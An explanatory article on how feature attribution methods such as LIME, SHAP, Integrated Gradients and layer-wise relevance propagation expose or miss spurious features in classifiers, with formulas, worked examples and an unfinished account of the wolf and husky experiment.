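# How Explanation Methods Expose Spurious Features in Classifiers, and Where They Fail

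## Why a classifier can be right for the wrong reason

A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a message, to one of several classes. Many classifiers are neural networks, which compute their outputs through long calculations with millions of adjustable numbers, and reading those numbers does not reveal why a photograph was classified as "wolf". Explanation methods try to reconstruct, after training, which parts of the input drove the output. They are best known for showing that a classifier gives correct answers for a bad reason. In one experiment, a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background rather than the animal. How much to trust such a finding depends on how the method produces it and on the results when researchers test it.

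### What a classifier learns from examples

Developers train a classifier to tell cows from camels rather than writing down a rule. They collect photographs, label each one "cow" or "camel", and run an optimisation algorithm that adjusts the model until its outputs agree with the labels as often as possible. The resulting function from inputs to labels may differ from the one the developers had in mind. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the algorithm finds. If the cows in the photographs mostly stand on grass, a function that detects grass will fit quite well.

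A feature is a property of the input on which the output can depend, such as grass, the shape of an animal's head, or a particular word in an email. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, formally define a feature in classification as a mapping from the input to a value, and call it relevant to the task if it takes exactly as many distinct values as there are classes. Their example is a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green, with two classes. The colour feature is 0 for red and 1 for green, and the digit feature is 0 for digits below 5 and 1 for the rest. If most of the low digits in the training set happen to be red, both features predict the label, and a model can reduce its errors by using either. In their experiments, the network picked up colour early in training, and the digit became dominant only later.

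Developers usually judge a classifier by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on data kept out of training. They commonly collect one set of examples and split it at random into training and test parts. A model that has only memorised its training photographs will do badly on the test photographs, but a model that recognises cows by the grass under them can still do well, because a random split leaves that grass in both parts.

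In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three also work on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, so you could not tell from a high score there which rule the network had learned. When the researchers tested it on pictures in which position was no longer tied to shape, accuracy fell to random guessing because the network had learned to go by position.

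The same is true when the misleading feature predicts the label imperfectly. Suppose that in a collection of bird photographs, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. A rule based only on the background would be 95% accurate on the training photographs and, apart from sampling noise, on the held-out ones. A bigger test set from the same source would only estimate that accuracy more precisely. The rule would be 50% accurate on photographs where each kind of bird appears equally often in front of either background.

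A real text classifier had a similar problem. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, describes a model trained to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The model reached 94% held-out accuracy, but an explanation of one of its predictions gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Removing the message headers did not fix the problem, because the classifier then picked up the names of frequent posters.

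Ordinary training does not favour the intended rule over one of these. Steinmann and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, that the unintended feature is often simpler to learn. It can also be less noisy than the intended one, in which case it predicts better on the data at hand. Collecting more data of the same kind does not reliably help, because large real-world datasets usually still contain many such features, as Geirhos and colleagues observe.

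### What makes a feature spurious

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the collected data but has no real connection to the task. Researchers also call it a shortcut, and call a model's reliance on one "Clever Hans" behaviour. Hans was a horse in Germany who, in the early 1900s, appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with his hoof. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) showed that he was responding to a tiny, involuntary upward jerk of the questioner's head when the taps reached the right number. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) uses the name for classifiers that score well by relying on an accidental cue, such as one that recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photograph.

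Steinmann and colleagues distinguish spurious correlations from shortcuts more finely than most. They treat a spurious correlation as a property of the data, and say a shortcut exists only once a model bases its decisions on that correlation. For example, a dataset can contain water behind nearly every waterbird without a given model using the water. Inspecting the data can reveal the correlation, but finding out whether there is a shortcut requires inspecting the model.

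Their formal definition starts with a subset of the input features, $F_{\text{relevant}}$, that solves the task in the intended way. Any correlation between the label and a feature outside this subset is spurious. $F_{\text{relevant}}$ depends on what the task is meant to be, so it can't be calculated from the data or the model. If the task is to classify birds by their own characteristics, the background is spurious. If the task is to classify them by habitat, the background is relevant and the plumage is spurious, even though the photographs, the model and its outputs may all be the same.

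The strength of a feature's correlation with the label cannot replace a judgement about whether the feature is spurious. Ye and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the class, but Steinmann and colleagues object that a feature can go with the label in every example and still be spurious. Knowing whether one variable causes the other does not settle the question either. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so statisticians would call their correlation spurious, yet a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do fairly well.

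Researchers use several standards for calling a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. In 126 papers, the objection was that the correlation would not hold on new data, in 104 that it was irrelevant to the task, in 80 that it might cause harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it (some papers appear in more than one group). These standards can conflict. For example, a texture that no human would rely on may still predict the label in new photographs. The new-data standard is also vague until someone specifies which data, because no correlation survives every possible change of circumstances.

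A classifier relies on a spurious feature when its output depends on the feature but, for this task, should not. An explanation method can provide evidence only of the dependence, and the reader must judge whether it is appropriate. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. If an explanation lists that number among the reasons for a prediction, readers can recognise the problem because they know that identification numbers do not cause disease.

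### Explanations after the fact

A post hoc explanation is computed after training and accounts for a model's output without changing the model. The most common form is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. If a model predicts flu, for example, sneezing and headache might get positive scores and the absence of fatigue a negative one. For images, researchers usually show the scores as a heatmap over the pixels. The main alternative is to build a model simple enough to read directly, though Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "inherently interpretable" is also a claim that needs verification.

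Most attributions concern one prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a single prediction enough to act on it and trusting the model in general, and one does not establish the other. A feature can matter a great deal for one photograph and hardly at all across the whole dataset, or the reverse. Lapuschkin and colleagues show this with a network that recognises ships. In some photographs the wheelhouse has the highest scores, in others the sails or the bow. Averaging the heatmaps of all the ships does not explain the model better, because the average highlights the middle of the picture. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a more useful way to get from single predictions to the whole model, which is to group similar heatmaps into clusters and treat each cluster as a separate strategy. A handful of sensible heatmaps is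 therefore weak evidence that the model has no shortcut, since the shortcut may operate only on photographs nobody examined.

An explanation can also mislead people by being plausible but not faithful. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what actually determines the model's output, while plausibility is how sensible it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using it would soon make better decisions, because reasonable-looking explanations would accompany correct answers. Yet the highlighted text would have played no part in producing any of the answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither people's opinion of an explanation's quality nor their success when using it should play a role in measuring its faithfulness.

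Spurious features make it especially easy to confuse a heatmap that looks right with one that shows what the classifier uses. A developer who expects the classifier to use the bird in an image may accept a heatmap that highlights the bird, even if the output depends on the water in the background. If the heatmap highlights the water instead, either the classifier or the explanation method could be flawed.

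Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the model, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs and ask instead how faithful it is for a particular model, task or region of inputs. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers must use proxies that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis with faithfulness as a core theme, still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

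### Checking a reconstruction against the outputs

Researchers can nevertheless test a particular explanation, because a claim about what drives the output has consequences for other outputs. The test has three steps:

1. The explanation picks out a feature. The output "waterbird", for instance, depends on the water behind the bird.
2. This implies how the output should change when the feature changes. With a meadow in place of the water and the bird left alone, the score for "waterbird" should fall.
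3. Someone makes the change, runs the model and compares the new output with the expected one.

Pfungst did this with the horse, Hans. If Hans stopped tapping when the questioner's head jerked upward, then withholding the jerk should make him tap too long. Pfungst told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until he himself had counted to 20, and Hans tapped 20. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results.

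Some recent definitions build the comparison into the meaning of faithfulness. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), an attribution is faithful if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects that researchers observe when they intervene, that is, when they deliberately change the input or the model's internal state. The definition adds a condition on the changes themselves: training must have prepared the model for inputs or states altered in this way. Otherwise a drop in the score might reflect only the strangeness of the altered photograph. *Vision* (2026) offers a simple measure of the effect,

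$$\Delta_{\mathrm{cf}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\lVert f(x) - f(x^{\mathrm{cf}})\rVert\,\big],$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ an input, and $x^{\mathrm{cf}}$ the same input with the supposedly important feature altered. The formula averages the change in output over many inputs. If the researchers have altered the feature a great deal and the average is still close to zero, the explanation was unfaithful.

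A heatmap alone completes only the first step, and arguably not all of it, because it marks pixels and leaves a person to interpret them. That person may decide the pixels show "water" when the relevant feature might equally be "blue" or "lower half of the picture". Some methods compute their scores by altering the input and rerunning the model, for example after greying out small patches. But Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, argue that pixel-level changes are unlikely to be enough to test a claim about a concept such as water.

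Atrey and colleagues studied game-playing programs rather than classifiers, but with the same kind of heatmap. In the video game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a heatmap highlighted the area around a gap in the wall, which seemed to confirm a popular belief that such programs learn to aim at gaps. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall so that the gap moved to the other side, the highlighted area did not move with it. They also collected 46 published claims about the behaviour of game-playing programs that cited heatmaps as evidence, and found additional or more direct experimental support for 3 of them.

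## How the reconstructions are computed

Some feature attribution methods compute scores by altering a photograph and rerunning the classifier, while others trace the calculation backwards through the network. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey both kinds in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. For example, measuring what a patch of snow contributed requires a version of the photograph without that snow, and there are many ways to replace it.

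### LIME, step by step

LIME, the method behind the wolf and husky explanation, stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works in the same way for a neural network as for any other classifier. LIME fits a surrogate model, which is a simple model that imitates the classifier near a single input. For a photograph, the steps are:

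1. Cut the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random subset of the superpixels greyed out. Describe each copy by a list of ones (visible) and zeros (grey).
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score for "wolf".
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks the more it differs from the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the ones and zeros, using only a few of the superpixels.

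The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. If a patch of snow has a coefficient of 0.3, making that patch visible adds 0.3 to the linear model's prediction of the wolf score.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one optimisation problem:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $f$ is the classifier's score for one class, and $G$ is the family of permitted surrogates. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly a surrogate $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ measures how complicated $g$ is. The explanation $\xi(x)$ is the surrogate with the smallest total. For the loss, LIME uses a weighted sum of squared errors:

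$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Each altered copy appears twice in the sum, once as a picture $z$ that the classifier can process and once as its list of ones and zeros $z'$. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is an exponential kernel that equals 1 for an unaltered copy and falls towards 0 as the distance $D$ from the original grows. A small width $\sigma$ makes the weight fall quickly, so only nearly intact copies influence the fit, while a large $\sigma$ makes all copies count about equally.

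The complexity term $\Omega(g)$ is zero if the linear model uses at most $K$ superpixels and infinite if it uses more, so $K$ is a hard limit. Finding the best $K$ superpixels exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximate the solution with a procedure they call K-Lasso. The Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Under a heavy penalty, all the coefficients are zero. Relaxing the penalty adds superpixels to the model one after another. K-Lasso takes $K$ superpixels from this sequence and refits their coefficients by least squares, without the penalty.

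LIME explains each class separately. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a photograph for which Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a score of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. The guitar was acoustic. For "electric guitar", the highlighted superpixels included the fretboard, which looks much the same on both instruments, so the mistake was understandable.

For text, words take the place of superpixels. *LIME* (2016), an introductory post on the method, uses the example "I hate this movie", whose altered copies include "I hate movie" and "I this movie". The post also tests LIME's explanation of a model that gave a newsgroup message a 0.57 probability of belonging to the atheism class. LIME attributed 0.14 and 0.12 of this to the words "Host" and "NNTP", so removing them should lower the probability to about 0.31. When the author removed them, the probability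 was close to that.

### What the surrogate cannot express

A surrogate can describe the classifier only in terms of the pieces it is given. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so no list of visible and hidden superpixels can represent it. The same would be true of a wolf classifier that relied on a photograph's overall brightness. LIME would still return some superpixels with positive coefficients, and a reader might mistake them for the reason for the classification.

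Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing users the result. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured this fit in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, for a network that sorts scanned documents into classes such as invoices and forms. They used $R^2$, which is 1 when the surrogate reproduces the scores perfectly and near 0 when it captures almost nothing. The average $R^2$ was 0.39 with superpixels from Quickshift and 0.22 with superpixels from SLIC, both standard algorithms. It rose to 0.56 when the pieces were the boxes that text-recognition software draws around printed text, but even these surrogates left much of the classifier's behaviour unexplained.

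The choice of pieces can also hide a shortcut. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that reveal the class, and earlier studies had found that classifiers rely on them. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents. With text boxes as the pieces, LIME ranked the code as the most important region in 15 of them. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. The code is small, so the superpixels that contained it were mostly background. Someone using only the superpixel explanations would probably have missed the shortcut.

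The explanation also depends on what replaces a hidden piece. Ribeiro and colleagues describe greying it out, but by default the LIME software fills each hidden superpixel with its own average colour, according to *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026). A patch of clean snow filled with its average colour still looks like snow, so hiding it may barely change the score. In one photograph of a sticking plaster, Lindl and colleagues tried eight fill colours, and none made the plaster the most important superpixel. When they instead filled the gaps with an image-generating network, which paints in a plausible background, the plaster ranked first. But the network can rebuild the hidden object from scraps left at its edges. In one test it restored the rose hips it was supposed to remove, until the researchers widened the hidden area by eight pixels.

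### Why repeated runs differ

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same photograph and classifier can give different explanations. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of the method. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) defines explanations as stable when repeated runs under the same conditions give statistically equal results.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) show in *S-LIME* how much LIME's explanations can vary between runs. They trained a classifier on breast cancer data, chose one case at random, and ran LIME on it 100 times. Each run used 1,000 altered copies of the case and reported the five most important features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed. A doctor who ran LIME once would not know that another run might replace two of the five features.

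Two parts of the procedure together cause this. The random sample makes every estimated effect slightly noisy, and the Lasso then turns small differences into all-or-nothing choices. If two features are almost equally important and there is room for only one, chance determines which one the user sees. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a statistical test at each step of the selection to check whether the two leading candidates would probably keep their order in a fresh sample. If not, the program draws more copies and starts again. When two features really are equally important, no number of copies will settle the order, so they recommend setting an upper limit on how many are drawn.

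LIME can also waste samples. In the common software version, as Lindl and colleagues describe it, LIME decides independently for each superpixel whether to hide it. With 50 superpixels and even odds, most copies will have between 18 and 32 hidden, and hardly any will resemble the original. *Green LIME* points out that many samples get weights barely above zero and so contribute almost nothing to the fit. Widening the kernel gives these samples more weight but makes the surrogate less local. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) therefore varied the number of samples and the neighbourhood size, and also reran LIME on a single input.

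Telnoff and colleagues found that how they divided the page greatly affected the stability of the explanations. They compared the importance rankings from repeated runs by rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings. The average was 0.43 for Quickshift, 0.79 for SLIC and 0.93 for text boxes. Part of the reason is the number of pieces, since a regression with fewer coefficients needs fewer samples. A plain four-by-four grid was the most stable, at 0.98, even though it ignored the content of the page. But when the researchers started from a blank page and restored regions in order of importance, the classifier's score recovered faster with the text-box ranking than with the grid ranking, which suggests that the most repeatable explanation was not the best guide to what the classifier uses.

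*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to repair LIME and sorts the method's problems into five groups: locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. Its table lists 48 variants, of which 23 address fidelity and 20 address stability. Some replace random sampling with clusters of real data, some choose the kernel width automatically, and one fits a quadratic surrogate instead of a linear one. It is hard to say which variant works best, because about half have no code that the reviewers could find, and many of the papers compared their variant only with the original LIME. Explanations labelled "LIME" may therefore come from quite different calculations, and a reader needs to know at least how the input was split into pieces, what replaced the removed pieces, the kernel width and the number of samples.

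### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

If the network itself is available, there is a cheaper way to measure sensitivity. The gradient of the score with respect to a pixel,

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

is the rate at which the score changes when the value of pixel $i$ changes very slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the pixels at once. A map of their sizes is often called a saliency map. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, by analogy with a linear model, where a feature's contribution is its coefficient times its value.

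Gradients measure the effect of only tiny changes, so they can miss important features when the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with one input, $x$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the method assigns $x$ no importance, although the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0. Similarly, a photograph might contain so much snow that slightly more or less makes no difference to the wolf score. The gradient at the snow pixels would then be close to zero even if the snow was the reason for the classification.

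Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a path. It starts from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that represents the absence of any features, such as a black image. It then changes the baseline gradually into the photograph, moving every pixel in a straight line towards its final value. The attribution to pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

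where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In practice a program approximates the integral by evaluating the gradient at 20 to 300 points.

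The attributions always add up to the difference between the score for the photograph and the score for the baseline, $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. How this total is divided among the pixels depends on the path and the baseline. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the photograph gets exactly zero, because $x_i - x_i' = 0$, even if the classifier depends on that pixel being black. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight path with a set of axioms. After others found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) offered new characterisations.

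Sarpong and Commey use the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$ to show how much the baseline matters. From the baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients assigns 1/2 to each input. From $(1, 0)$, it assigns 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. Both results are calculated correctly, but they explain different changes, because $x_1$ is already 1 in the second baseline.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to the features of a prediction under the name SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. For a photograph, the players are the superpixels. Imagine starting with all of them hidden and revealing them one at a time in random order. Each time, record how much the score changes when superpixel $i$ appears.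 Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $M$ superpixels, $S$ is a subset that does not contain $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the superpixels in $S$ are visible. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of the superpixels. As with Integrated Gradients, the values add up to the difference between the score with everything visible and the score with everything hidden.

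An exact calculation needs the score for every possible subset. With 50 superpixels there are about $10^{15}$ subsets, so programs have to estimate. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP does so with the same kind of regression as LIME. It drops the complexity penalty and replaces the exponential kernel with

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M - |z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of visible superpixels. This kernel gives most weight to copies in which almost everything is visible or almost everything is hidden. With ten superpixels, a copy with a single superpixel visible counts 70 times as much as a copy with five. For the original photograph and the fully hidden one the weight is infinite, which forces the surrogate to match both scores exactly. If the regression covers all the subsets, its coefficients are the Shapley values. LIME's usual kernel does not produce them, and Lundberg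 and Lee proved that among linear surrogates of this form, only Shapley values satisfy three properties they considered desirable.

The formula does not specify how to compute $v(S)$, and a classifier cannot process a photograph with holes in it. One option is to fill the holes with a fixed baseline such as grey. Another is to fill them with pieces of other training photographs and average the scores. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as a conditional average, taken over inputs that match the visible features. This average is hard to estimate, so they suggest treating the features as independent, which amounts to the second option. The two averages agree when the features are independent but can differ when they are not. For example, snow in one corner of a photograph usually means there is snow in the other corner too.

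Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can also disagree when they share a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 3)$. Along the straight path between them, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients assigns it the entire change of 1. In the Shapley calculation, the output rises only once both variables have their final values, so the variable changed second gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each variable 1/2. They call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

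### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output and passes it backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call the quantity it passes back "relevance". At the output, the relevance is the score itself. Each unit of the network then divides its relevance among the units that fed into it, until all of it has reached the pixels. The guiding principle is conservation, meaning that every layer should hold the same total:

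$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}.$$

The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to contributions. If unit $i$ has the value $x_i$ and a connection of strength $w_{ij}$ to unit $j$, it contributes $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to the input of $j$. With $z_j$ as the sum of all these contributions and a constant $b_j$ known as the bias, unit $i$ receives

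$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j.$$

The relevance of unit $i$ is the sum of the relevance it receives from all the units it feeds. For example, if a unit with relevance 0.8 and no bias has two inputs that contribute 3 and 1, those inputs receive 0.6 and 0.2.

The rule becomes erratic when contributions nearly cancel. If the inputs contributed 3 and −2.9, then $z_j$ is 0.1, and they receive 24 and −23.2. These still add up to 0.8, but a heatmap built from such numbers would be useless. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. The epsilon rule adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to $z_j$, or subtracts it when $z_j$ is negative, so that the denominator cannot come too close to zero. Some relevance then disappears. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the inputs receive 12 and −11.6, and half of the 0.8 is gone. The alpha-beta rule instead treats positive and negative contributions separately:

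$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} + \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1.$$

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$, the inputs in the example receive 1.6 and −0.8. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives all the relevance to the positive input.

Bach and colleagues present LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, so the same network can have several LRP heatmaps for the same photograph. They show that conservation alone does not make a heatmap meaningful, using a rule that conserves relevance but gives every input the same sign. Sarpong and Commey note that in a network made of linear steps and ReLU units (which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero), with no biases, applying LRP's epsilon rule at every layer amounts to multiplying the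 gradient by the input. LRP would then have the same trouble as that method with scores that have levelled off.

### Other methods in brief

The experiments on spurious features also use several other methods. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the score drops. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the photograph, each with random noise added, which makes the heatmap less speckled. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as they pass backwards through ReLU units, so the result is no longer the gradient of the classifier's score.

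Grad-CAM uses the output of an image network's last convolutional layer, a stack of coarse maps that each show where in the picture some pattern occurs. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together and keeps only the positive values. The result is a blurry heatmap that shows a region rather than individual pixels.

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) explains predictions in terms of concepts rather than pixels. A researcher collects pictures of a concept, such as snow, along with random pictures, and finds the direction in the network's internal values that separates the two groups. TCAV measures how often a small step in that direction would raise the score for "wolf". Influence functions trace a prediction to the training data rather than the input. They estimate, without retraining the model, how the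 output would change if a training example had counted slightly more or less.

### Two patches of snow

A small example shows how these calculations can differ when the classifier is fully known. A photograph consists of three patches: snow on the left, snow on the right, and the animal. The wolf score is 0.9 if at least one patch of snow is visible and 0.1 otherwise, whether or not the animal is visible. The table gives the attributions from six calculations.

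| Calculation | Left snow | Right snow | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one patch at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, grey baseline | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Linear fit, all combinations weighted equally | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Linear fit with LIME's kernel, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Shapley values, holes filled from training photographs | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Shapley values, conditional | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

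Occlusion corresponds to the first row. Covering the snow on the left leaves the snow on the right visible, so the score stays at 0.9, and covering only the right gives the same result. A reader would conclude that the snow does not matter, or that nothing in the photograph does, although the snow determines the score. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared LIME with a method that removes one word at a time. The simpler method did much worse on decision trees because changing a single feature often did not change the prediction.

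The Shapley calculation with a grey baseline starts from a score of 0.1. Whichever patch of snow appears first raises the score to 0.9, and the other then adds nothing. Each patch comes first in half of the orders, so each gets half of the 0.8 increase, or 0.4. A reader would correctly conclude from these values that the classifier uses the snow and ignores the animal. Removing one patch would leave the score at 0.9, but the reader would probably expect it to fall to 0.5. That would happen with a classifier that starts at 0.1 and adds 0.4 for each patch, which has the same Shapley values.

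Fitting a linear model to all eight combinations of visible and hidden patches, with equal weights, gives coefficients equal to the Shapley values and a constant of 0.3. The surrogate predicts 0.3 with no snow, 0.7 with one snow patch and 1.1 with both. The true scores are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, so every prediction is off by 0.2. This is an example of the second of Ribeiro and colleagues' limits, because a linear model cannot represent "either patch is enough". A reader who sees only the coefficients would draw the same conclusions as from the Shapley values, but one who also sees the errors can tell that the coefficients leave something out. Kernel SHAP gives the same coefficients with a constant of 0.1, so its predictions are exact when both snow patches or neither are visible and off by 0.4 when only one is.

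The equal-weight fit matches the Shapley values only because there are two patches of snow. An equal-weight fit produces Banzhaf values, another quantity from game theory, which Sarpong and Commey describe as weighting every combination equally, rather than every order. If there were three patches and any one were enough, each would have a Shapley value of 0.27 but a Banzhaf value of 0.2.

The user's choice of kernel width $\sigma$ can also move the snow from decisive to negligible in LIME. If the distance between a copy and the original is the square root of the number of hidden patches, each patch of snow gets a coefficient of 0.22 at $\sigma = 1$ and about 0.01 at $\sigma = 0.5$. A very wide kernel restores the equal-weight fit, while a very narrow one makes LIME behave like the removal of one patch at a time, because only copies with at most one hidden patch still count. If LIME may use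 only one superpixel ($K = 1$), the two patches of snow are tied, and which one appears in the explanation depends on the random sample.

Gradients require scores for partly faded patches, which the example does not define. Suppose each patch of snow can fade smoothly from full strength (1) to grey (0), and the score is $0.1 + 0.8\,(s_1 + s_2 - s_1 s_2)$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the strengths. This formula matches the original scores whenever each patch is fully visible or fully grey. In the full photograph both gradients are zero, which is as misleading as removing one patch at a time. Integrated Gradients, starting from the grey image, assigns 0.4 to each patch.

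The last two rows of the table depend on the training data. Suppose that half of the training photographs show wolves with snow on both sides, and the other half show huskies with no snow. The average score is then 0.5, which leaves 0.4 to explain. If each incomplete picture is filled in from a randomly chosen training photograph, each patch of snow gets 0.2 and the animal gets 0. The conditional version averages only over training photographs that match what is visible. Once the wolf is visible, all the matching photographs have snow, so the average rises to 0.9, just as it does when a patch of snow is visible. The animal therefore gets the same value as each patch of snow, although the classifier does not use it. Someone checking for a shortcut could take this as evidence that the classifier uses the wolf.

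If a patch has a Shapley value of 0.4 but removing it alone doesn't change the score, something else in the picture can probably keep the score high without it. Hiding both patches of snow together would confirm this if the score fell to 0.1. However, a real photograph with 50 superpixels has 1,225 pairs to test, and a snowy background may cover a dozen superpixels, any one of which might be enough to keep the score high.

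## The wolf and husky experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to know whether seeing explanations of a classifier's predictions helps people notice that it is flawed. They needed a classifier with a known flaw, so they made one that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow. Many later accounts omit that the flaw was deliberate and describe researchers who were surprised to find that a working model relied on snow.

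### A deliberately bad classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They did not train a neural network on these photographs. Instead they fed each one into Google's Inception network, which Google had already trained on other images, and took the numbers that came out of an early stage, the first max-pooling layer. These numbers were the features for a logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

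$$P(\text{wolf} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h(x) + b)}}.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of numbers for photograph $x$. Training on the wolf and husky photographs determined only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$.

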